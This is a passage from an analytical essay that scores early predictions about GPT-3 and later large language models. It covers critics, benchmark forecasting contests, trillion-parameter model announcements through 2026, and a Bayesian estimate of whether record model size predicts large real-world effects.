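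On 15 July 2020, about five weeks after OpenAI began a private trial of GPT-3, Bukatin (2020) concluded from users' reports in *Transformer Revolution* that "a new epoch has started". He considered the transition at least as consequential as the one in 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks the leading method for recognising images, and thought technology might begin changing "at arbitrarily fast rate at any moment".

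The comparison with AlexNet makes the first claim specific enough to assess for AI research, where it looks reasonable in hindsight. For society at large, the claim is too vague to be proven wrong. The second claim is hedged with "might" and "at any moment", so nothing that has happened since could refute it. Bukatin was more definite when he observed that researchers were ready to combine transformers with all kinds of other methods. In a March 2024 update, he could point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to the video generator Sora. There he also called GPT-4 "the next truly big revolution" and the first model with sparks of true understanding.

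A few people tried to make more exact predictions by extrapolating GPT-3's test results to larger models. *Predictions for GPT-N* grouped the benchmarks by the shape of their curves. Scores on ten English tests, including LAMBADA, RACE and WiC, seemed to be levelling off, while those on TriviaQA and SuperGLUE kept rising in a straight line. The author warned that the curves covered only three orders of magnitude in model size. PaLM later scored above chance on WiC, so at least that curve had not reached its limit.

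*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* judged that another hundredfold increase in compute was unlikely to be enough to beat many of the benchmarks. This prediction is hard to check because later models also gained from better text and training methods, so a hundred times GPT-3's compute no longer corresponds to any one level of ability.

### The sceptics

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who tried to temper the excitement about GPT-3. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he wrote, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's July 2020 article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. He called the model impressive but prone to silly mistakes, and said that AI would change the world but that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse".

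The last part was right, since far more capable models followed. Whether the hype was excessive depends on whose hype is meant. In a comment on *Sam Altman and Ezra Klein on the AI revolution*, a reader who had followed events closely recalls that real overhyping began only in late July, once people had tried the model, and that Altman was responding to this. According to Branwen, researchers had shown remarkably little interest in the paper in May. GPT-3 may therefore have gone from underrated to overrated within two months.

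The MIT Technology Review article makes its own prediction in the subheading, that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence". This can't be scored without a test for true intelligence. The article also mentions in passing that such a tool might, among other uses, power better chatbots and help people write code. Both became major uses of language models.

In the best-known critique, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020), Marcus and Davis doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards artificial general intelligence. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague ran their tests. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

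Marcus and Davis acknowledged that GPT-3 answered the juice question correctly when they reworded it as a multiple-choice problem with a long introduction. They objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. They concluded that more data makes for more fluent language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander had already described a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a new model fails, a bigger model does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He bet that increasing model size would keep fixing such failures.

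GPT-4's success is weak evidence that greater size caused the improvement. GPT-4 also had extensive post-training, and the problems had been online long enough that they could have been in its training data. But anyone who concluded from the cranberry juice problem that language models could never solve such problems was proved wrong within three years.

The general claim has held up better than the examples. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus wrote that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" wouldn't solve hallucinations and reasoning. He has a point about reasoning, because OpenAI's largest gains came from reinforcement learning while pretraining loss hardly moved. Neither he nor Davis said how reliable a model would have to be to count as trustworthy, and there is evidence for either view in 2026, since the models that help settle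 famous mathematical problems also produce office work that Epoch AI's staff would send back.

Another commenter there describes a later bet of Marcus's that is much easier to check. Marcus loses only if an AI produces something like a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery by the end of 2027.

The blogger nostalgebraist took a position in between. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he called the new models a huge advance on earlier ones, but thought that many people on LessWrong saw GPT-3 as far smarter than it was. He was equally impatient with people who were unimpressed by a simple recipe for improving it. His position is sensible, but it can't be scored as a prediction because he wrote only that larger models "may" disappoint.

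### The workshop and the first products

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. One participant compared the steady gains from scale to a law of physics, and several expected the gains to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. The gains did continue, although the later ones owe much to training text and methods. Participants also largely agreed that models handling images and sound as well as text would become more common. OpenAI released DALL-E, which generates images from text, before the summary was published.

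Some workshop participants suggested that a developer might have a lead of only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. Jurassic-1, which is slightly larger than GPT-3, came out in August 2021. That estimate was slightly too short if the lead is measured from the workshop, ten months earlier, and clearly too short if it is measured from the GPT-3 paper, fifteen months earlier.

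The workshop participants disagreed about social effects or asked questions about them. One was sceptical that AI would make disinformation much worse, since people had raised the same alarm about Photoshop. Another suggested that machine-written disinformation might become hard or impossible to detect from its content. They discussed which jobs language models should automate, but did not estimate how many they would. Stanford's account of the workshop, *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021), lists the effects on the economy as unknown, which was fair because economists still struggle to measure them.

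By spring 2021 some journalists were less cautious. Digital Trends' *Language supermodel* said that GPT-3 was "quietly ushering in the A.I. revolution" and that after nine months it was living up to its billing as a game changer. One of the article's commercial examples, the writing-tools start-up Copy.ai, had monthly recurring revenue of $67,000, or about $800,000 a year. At the end of 2025, three AI developers together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion. A large industry did follow, but little evidence in 2021 pointed to its size, and the article gave no date or amount by which its prediction could have been proved wrong.

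### A scenario written in August 2021

The most detailed forecast of the period came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who described each year from 2022 to 2026 in an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded his claims for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
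| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

This is one person's grading, and many of the claims leave room for judgement. The record is still very good for an essay published more than a year before ChatGPT, though predictions were less accurate the further ahead they looked. Collier (2026) calls Kokotajlo's predictions "frighteningly accurate" in an interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

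Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the errors in Kokotajlo's predictions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

Kokotajlo, one of the best forecasters of the period, wrote that the biggest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters. A reader objected that this meant a sharp slowdown after the jump to GPT-3, and asked about a rumour that GPT-4 would have 32 trillion. Kokotajlo replied that he did expect a slowdown for dense models. If a dense model with 32 trillion parameters appeared by 2023, he would be surprised and would expect transformative AI sooner, unless the model did worse than the scaling trends implied. PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion parameters,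 and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

### The scores

| Date | Source | Claim | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | LessWrong user | GPT-3 will have 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Technical | Hit |
| March 2019 | LessWrong user | GPT-3 will generate and describe pictures | Technical | Miss |
| March 2019 | LessWrong user | The public won't know of GPT-3 until 2021 | Commercial | Miss |
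| 2020 | *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Models with trillions of parameters are possible and useful | Technical | Hit, by total parameters |
| 2020 | *The Scaling Hypothesis* | WinoGrande will fall by 10 trillion parameters | Technical | Too vague |
| 2020 | *The Scaling Hypothesis* | An arms race is unlikely | Commercial | Miss |
| July 2020 | Bukatin | Researchers will combine transformers with other methods | Technical | Hit |
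| July 2020 | Bukatin | A new epoch has started | Social | Too vague |
| July 2020 | Altman | GPT-3 is an early glimpse of what AI will do | Technical | Hit |
| July 2020 | Altman | AI will change the world | Social | Too early to say |
| August 2020 | Marcus and Davis | More data won't make trustworthy intelligence | Technical | Too vague |
| October 2020 | Tamkin and colleagues | Models that also handle images will spread | Technical | Hit |
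| October 2020 | Tamkin and colleagues | Gains from scale will continue well beyond GPT-3 | Technical | Hit |
| October 2020 | Tamkin and colleagues | Rivals may catch up in six to nine months | Commercial | Miss, perhaps narrowly |
| October 2020 | Tamkin and colleagues | Disinformation may become impossible to detect | Social | Too vague |
| Spring 2021 | Digital Trends | GPT-3 is ushering in the AI revolution | Social | Too vague |
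| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | The biggest models of 2023 will have half a trillion parameters | Technical | Hit, for published dense models |
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | AI propaganda will increase | Social | Miss |

Seven of the ten technical claims were hits. None of the three commercial claims or five social claims were, though three of the social claims are too vague to score. The sample is small and the choice of claims was far from random, so these results suggest a pattern but don't establish it.

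### Contests on AI benchmarks

Forecasting contests avoid most of these problems because the organisers fix the date and the measure beforehand. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. About 60 to 70 people took part. They predicted the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. The first year went like this:

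| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

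The best score on the MATH benchmark in August 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in a year, and it rose by 43. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Chinchilla held the MMLU record despite being smaller than GPT-3, so model size would have been a poor predictor of that result.

The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google published the record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. Had Google published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high. But the next year's forecast would still have been far too low. The result in June 2023 was 69.6%, when the forecasters had predicted 21% and had not expected even 52% until 2025.

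Low pay doesn't explain the error. The prizes averaged only about $20 per forecaster per question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would beat Minerva's from 2022.

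*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) also predicted that, if accuracy kept rising as slowly with model size as it had so far, substantial progress on MATH would take better algorithms and not just scale. This was mostly right. Minerva had been trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The next gain, of 19 points, came from a version of GPT-4. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) attributed about 6 of those points to a larger, better-trained base model and suspected that about 8 came from training on step-by-step solutions. Gains on MMLU that year, by contrast, came mainly from scaling up.

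Forecasters also got better at predicting benchmark results. For June 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters, however, again put MMLU far too low. Their median in July 2022 was only 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

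The 2022 tournament whose superforecasters were so doubtful about transformative AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked about benchmarks too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
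| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises in a row all stemmed from the same advances in language models, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be. The experts did better than the other group, but their forecasts were still too low. Across all 38 questions that had come due, including some on subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

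### Technical, commercial and social claims

So far, people seem to have underestimated what AI would be able to do and overestimated how much society would react. Some commercial claims seem to have been too high and others too low. Larger sets of forecasts allow a better test.

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions on AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts leaned neither too high nor too low, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that error was small enough to be due to chance.

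This fits the pattern, with some reservations. One hardware measure covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training language models. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it. An earlier, smaller set of Metaculus forecasts, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias in either direction, though it had too few questions to split by subject.

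Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a newer survey, fits this pattern less well. It reviews the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025, which were about right overall on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. But these people already expected rapid progress, and half of them thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. More typical forecasters might have guessed too low.

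The survey respondents did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, as the more optimistic respondents did, they would still have predicted only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

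Forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark results from about 2019 to 2022, but this tendency has since weakened, at least among people who follow AI closely. The commercial part of the pattern doesn't hold up, because forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high in one period and forecasts of revenue were much too low in the other. Forecasts of social reactions overestimated both the wave of propaganda and the level of public concern, but these are only two cases, and they involve quite different things.

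Benchmark forecasts tend to be too low because researchers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, and developers then work on exactly those tasks. The labour market and public opinion are not set up this way, so rapid progress on MATH was a poor guide to how soon anything outside mathematics would change.

### Which predictions people remember

Anyone looking for predictions from 2020 will mostly find the ones that turned out well. People link to Branwen's essay because models did keep getting better with scale, and they interviewed Kokotajlo because his scenario resembled what happened. People whose scenarios from the summer of 2020 were wrong have had little reason to mention them, and nobody else has had reason to look for them.

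Luck alone would produce some impressive records. If 1,000 people each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them would get all five right (1,000 / 2⁵), and someone who heard only from those 31 would mistake their luck for skill. Luck is not a good explanation of Kokotajlo's record, because his 35 claims are too many and too detailed, but it could easily explain why someone is known for a single correct remark about GPT-3.

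Some of the evidence has also disappeared. One of the posts that Bukatin cited for his new epoch was gone by 2024 because its author had deleted it. Reported failures are also selected. Marcus and Davis explained in the notes to their experiments that they had first tried their prompts on a game that used a version of GPT-3, and had dropped the ones it answered sensibly without keeping a record. They acknowledged that the remaining examples were not a representative sample. Their article shows that GPT-3 could fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often, and collections of the model's best poems have the same limitation.

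Forecasting contests are the best protection against selective reporting because they keep every forecast, but even a good record in them has limited use. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on short-run questions in its 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Being right about the MATH benchmark or the size of GPT-3 is therefore little reason to trust someone about transformative AI. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

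## What followed other announcements of very large models

People remember GPT-3's launch for the same reason they remember successful forecasts: a great deal followed. Developers have since announced many other models of record or near-record size, and most of the early ones had little effect outside research. The table compares the best-known ones with an earlier model from the same developer:

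| Announced | Model | Parameters | Earlier model | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer (Google) | 1.6 trillion | T5-XXL, 11 billion | about 140 |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 (BAAI) | 1.75 trillion | Wu Dao 1.0, 11.3 billion | about 155 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | Turing-NLG, 17 billion | 31 |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion | 4 |
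| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Not published | GPT-4o, not published | Unknown |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | about 2 trillion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 5 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 2.8 |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | Qwen3-Max, over 1 trillion | under 2.4 |

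Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM are dense models. The others with published sizes are mixtures of experts.

### The trillion-parameter models of 2021

Switch Transformer had nine times as many parameters as GPT-3. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) wanted to find out whether extra parameters help even if the arithmetic per token stays the same, not to make a model nine times as capable. Their largest model had about 140 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, Google's earlier dense model, but did only a seventh of the arithmetic for each passage of text. They claimed that it reached a given loss four times as fast on the same computing budget, and they made no predictions about society.

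After 500,000 training steps, the model's loss was only modestly better than T5-XXL's, at 1.04 compared with 1.10. A related model with 395 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the larger model, used as much computation as T5-XXL and reached a loss of 1.01. It also scored higher on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, with 89.6% compared with the larger model's 87.7%.

A year later, all three designers had moved to a smaller model. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) reported that the 1.6-trillion-parameter model had done worse than smaller models after fine-tuning on benchmarks such as SuperGLUE. Their new model had 269 billion parameters but did about as much arithmetic as a dense model with 32 billion. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent figure for the 1.6-trillion-parameter model as 2 billion. Although the record-breaking model was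 only an intermediate step, the method eventually succeeded, and most large models are now mixtures of experts.

The claims for Wu Dao 2.0 were much bolder. In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-funded laboratory, presented it as the largest model ever, ten times the size of GPT-3. At the launch, BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer" (Du, 2021, *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*). Its vice chairman, Huang Tiejun, thought that big models alone would not be enough.

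The project's leader, Tang Jie, also introduced a "virtual student" based on Wu Dao and predicted that it would go from the level of a six-year-old to that of a twelve-year-old within a year, according to AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021). He named no test of either level, so nobody can score the prediction properly. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* mentions talks about using the Wu Dao tools at Alibaba, the search engine Sogou and the Xinhua news agency.

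In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) concluded that Wu Dao 2.0 had been "overhyped". Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of separate models, although news reports had described a single system that could do everything from writing text to predicting protein shapes. BAAI never published a paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could not assess it.

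In August 2022, fourteen months after the launch, BAAI and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a dense model with 130 billion parameters. In Tsinghua's account of the project, the team writes that it had "significantly underestimated" the difficulty of training a model with over 100 billion parameters. This would be odd if the team already routinely trained dense models ten times that size. In June 2023 BAAI introduced Wu Dao 3.0, a family of smaller open models that Chinese start-ups could build on, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Long and Mostly Short of China’s Newest GPT* (2023).

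Other models from this period had even more parameters. In October 2021 Alibaba announced M6-10T, with 10 trillion. By Ding and Xiao's figures, Alibaba trained it on 512 chips in ten days, using 5.5 × 10²¹ operations. That is about a 57th of GPT-3's training compute, for a model with 57 times as many parameters. In April 2022 BAAI, Alibaba and others followed with BaGuaLu, which had 14.5 trillion parameters and a training system that could handle up to 174 trillion. Its developers called it "brain-scale". BaGuaLu had five times as many parameters as Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, so total parameter count is not a reliable measure of progress.

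### Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM

Megatron-Turing NLG was a more straightforward successor to GPT-3, because it was dense and three times as large. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) reported record results on several benchmarks but presented the model largely as an engineering achievement. The parameters and related values alone took up more than 10 terabytes of memory during training, and the researchers had to spread each copy of the model over 280 chips. They hoped their methods would help others train large models.

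Within six months of Microsoft announcing its record-size model, Megatron-Turing NLG, the much smaller Chinchilla had outperformed it. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of Megatron-Turing NLG.

Google announced PaLM in April 2022. It was only 2% larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, but Google had trained it on far more text. Google's researchers reported that it beat the average human score on BIG-bench. Eleven months later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared GPT-4 with the best earlier language models. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems on HumanEval, the coding benchmark, and PaLM solved 26.2%. The gap was smaller on WinoGrande, the pronoun test, where GPT-4 scored 87.5% and PaLM 85.1%. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) reports that Google's next model, PaLM 2, improved on PaLM in mathematics,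 programming and languages despite having fewer parameters.

PaLM was an important research model, and Google's later chatbots benefited from the work. But a year after PaLM's launch, it was ChatGPT that had reached the general public. Ding and Xiao write that the race to build larger models slowed after Chinchilla.

### The rumour about GPT-4

One of the most widely shared announcements of a very large model was false. In August 2021, Wired quoted Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, as saying that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. He attributed the number to conversations with OpenAI, and he also had a commercial reason to expect huge models. VentureBeat (2021) reported that month that Cerebras was offering hardware for models with up to 120 trillion parameters, and Feldman pointed out that the largest models had grown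 a thousandfold in two years.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* is an apology by a writer who helped spread a rumour about the model's size. About 100,000 people read his September 2021 article, "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters". Altman denied the number at an online meeting soon afterwards. The writer published a correction in April 2022, but the rumour spread most widely after ChatGPT appeared that November. Two images showing GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous GPT-4 got some 5 million views. In January 2023 Altman called the number "complete bullshit", as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reported.

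GPT-4 came out two months later and was much better than GPT-3. Someone who had believed the rumour and predicted a great improvement would have been right, but for a bad reason. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3, a large increase but far less than the 571-fold growth in parameters that the images implied. The excitement also depended little on evidence, since millions of people saw a parameter count and drew conclusions about an unreleased model.

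### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025) called the model "our largest and best model for chat yet" but gave no parameter count. OpenAI promised broader knowledge, more natural conversation and fewer invented facts. Quartz reported that Altman described the model as "giant" and "expensive" and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. On launch day, Kahn (2025) judged in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model's capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors.

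GPT-4.5 was also very expensive. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI told developers that they would lose access to GPT-4.5 in July and recommended GPT-4.1 instead. Techzine's *GPT-4.5 via API is nearing its end* called this remarkably fast. Some developers were disappointed, and one wrote in a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-4.1 was far from matching GPT-4.5 in their own tests. The extra size seems to have improved the model, but not enough to justify the price when reasoning models were improving so quickly.

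Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. Meta said the model had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. It then postponed the release and had not published the model by the end of the year.

### What laboratories publish instead of sizes

OpenAI stopped publishing the sizes of its leading models with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data. It instead reports exam results, including a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and OpenAI's successful forecast of the model's loss. When Google introduced its Gemini models later that year, it gave sizes only for the smallest ones, which run on phones. Anthropic does not publish sizes either.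 *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) gives only outside estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models have trillions of parameters.

These companies now promote their models with benchmark scores, prices and how much text a model can take in. In the posts discussed earlier, Pachocki and Kaplan also published loss curves for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

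Most of the recent announcements of record size come from developers who let people download their models, because anyone with the files can count the parameters. DeepSeek updated V4 Pro in August 2026 without any obvious announcement page, and Willison (2026) took its size, 1.7 trillion parameters, from the published files. A list of announced sizes no longer includes most of the strongest models, so a new "record" may be smaller than a model whose size is undisclosed.

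### The models of 2026

Chang describes parameter count as a primary measure of an AI's capabilities and reports that Chinese developers are moving quickly to models with over a trillion parameters. DeepSeek passed a trillion with V4 in April, and Moonshot AI and Alibaba went well beyond that in July. Moonshot called Kimi K3 its "most capable model to date".

These models are much better than the trillion-parameter models of 2021. By October, large Chinese models had come close to the best American ones. That month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 55 on its index of several benchmarks. By Willison's account, that put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

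But a small model from the same summer came close too. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 63 times as many. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in size, because the DeepSeek model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. A single index can also miss differences in knowledge or reliability. Even so, parameter counts would have predicted these two scores very poorly.

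It is too early to say what will have happened a year after these launches. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company planned to train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max. Dunya News' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026) reports that Wu compared the start of "Machine Intelligence" to the industrial revolution in the same speech. He predicted that machines would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much "thinking" as all of humanity, up from less than 3% as much today.

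That would be at least a 33,000-fold increase, but Wu gave no date and did not explain how to measure thinking. He also said that the era's truly groundbreaking products had not yet arrived. Alibaba had already reached the planned size five years earlier with M6-10T, which had 10 trillion parameters. The new model will surely be far more capable than M6-10T because Alibaba now has much more compute, better text and better training methods.

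### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer announces a model of record size. How much should this raise a forecaster's estimate that large effects will follow within three years? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the forecaster's estimate before learning the model's size, and the posterior is the estimate afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how common record size is among launches that led to large effects with how common it is among launches that did not:

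likelihood ratio = P(record size | large effects) / P(record size | no large effects)

A model can be said to have "large effects" if, within three years of its launch, at least 100 million people a month use a product built on it or on a tuned successor. Nine launches from 2020 to 2022 can serve as cases. Five of the models set size records, either overall or among dense models: GPT-3, Switch Transformer, Wu Dao 2.0, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM. The other four were Jurassic-1, Gopher, Chinchilla and GLM-130B.

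By this definition only GPT-3 had large effects. ChatGPT, which ran on a tuned successor of GPT-3, passed 100 million monthly users in early 2023 by analysts' estimates. GPT-3 was of record size, as were four of the eight models without large effects, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. With a prior of 10%, the posterior odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

One success is not enough to show that every successful model is of record size. A common correction is to add one imaginary record-size launch and one imaginary smaller launch to both the successes and the failures, so that neither share can reach 0 or 100% on so little evidence. The share of record-size launches then becomes 2 in 3 among successes and 5 in 10 among failures. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3 and the posterior to 13%, only three percentage points above the prior.

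### Changing the threshold and the cases

The result depends on several choices that reasonable people could make differently. This table applies the same correction and keeps the prior at 10%:

| Change | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 13% |
| Count PaLM as a success | 1.7 | 16% |
| Count InstructGPT as a separate launch | 1.0 | 10% |
| Add four more record-size models | 1.0 | 10% |
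| Require 100 million users a week | 0.9 | 9% |

PaLM counts as a success if newly trained successors are included, since Google's chatbot later ran on PaLM 2 and then on Gemini. InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI introduced in early 2022, led to ChatGPT at least as directly as GPT-3 did, but it did not set a size record. The four additional models are M6-10T, BaGuaLu and two large dense models from China, Huawei's PanGu-α and Inspur's Yuan 1.0. If the threshold is 100 million weekly users, GPT-3 counts as a failure, because OpenAI did not report reaching that number until November 2023, six months too late.

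The choice of which models below record size to include matters even more. Developers have released many small language models that few people used. Adding 90 of them to the original nine launches lowers the share of failures that are of record size to about 5% and raises the likelihood ratio to 13. But the prior of 10% is then far too high, because only one of the 99 launches succeeded. With a prior of 1%, the posterior is 12%, almost the same as before. Someone who combined the high ratio with the high prior would get 60%, which is badly wrong.

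No launch has been transformative, in the sense of leading to world economic growth of 20 to 30% a year, so nobody knows what share of transformative models would be of record size. Even if all of them were, the likelihood ratio from the original nine cases would be only 1.8, because five of the nine launches were of record size and none was transformative. A forecaster who gave transformative AI a 1% chance within three years could raise that to 1.8% at most. Raising it to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 99.

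### Overlapping periods and the boom after 2022

The nine cases are very few, and they aren't independent, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 falls within the three years after every launch. If the definition of success had required only that AI come into mass use, without tying this to a particular model, all nine launches would count as successes, including Wu Dao 2.0. There would be no failures to compare them with, so the likelihood ratio would be impossible to estimate.

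The effects of later launches are hard to separate from those of the wider AI boom. By the time OpenAI announced GPT-4.5, ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users and technology companies were already spending enormous sums on data centres. This spending also makes record-size models more likely, since it pays for the chips to train them. If announcements of such models coincide with large effects after 2022, investment may be the cause of both.

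If AI has changed the economy a great deal by July 2029, three years after Kimi K3's launch, the change will have followed the release of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It will also have followed the release of Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model that came out a few weeks after Kimi K3, so the timing alone won't show that model size predicted the change.

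## How accurate technology forecasts have been, including those made at launch

Nine language model launches are too few to show how often confident predictions about a new technology come true. People have been forecasting other technologies for much longer, and researchers have scored several large collections of those forecasts. In the two collections with the clearest results, fewer than half of the forecasts came true on time. In one of the two, forecasts about computing did much better, which sounds encouraging for forecasts based on model size.

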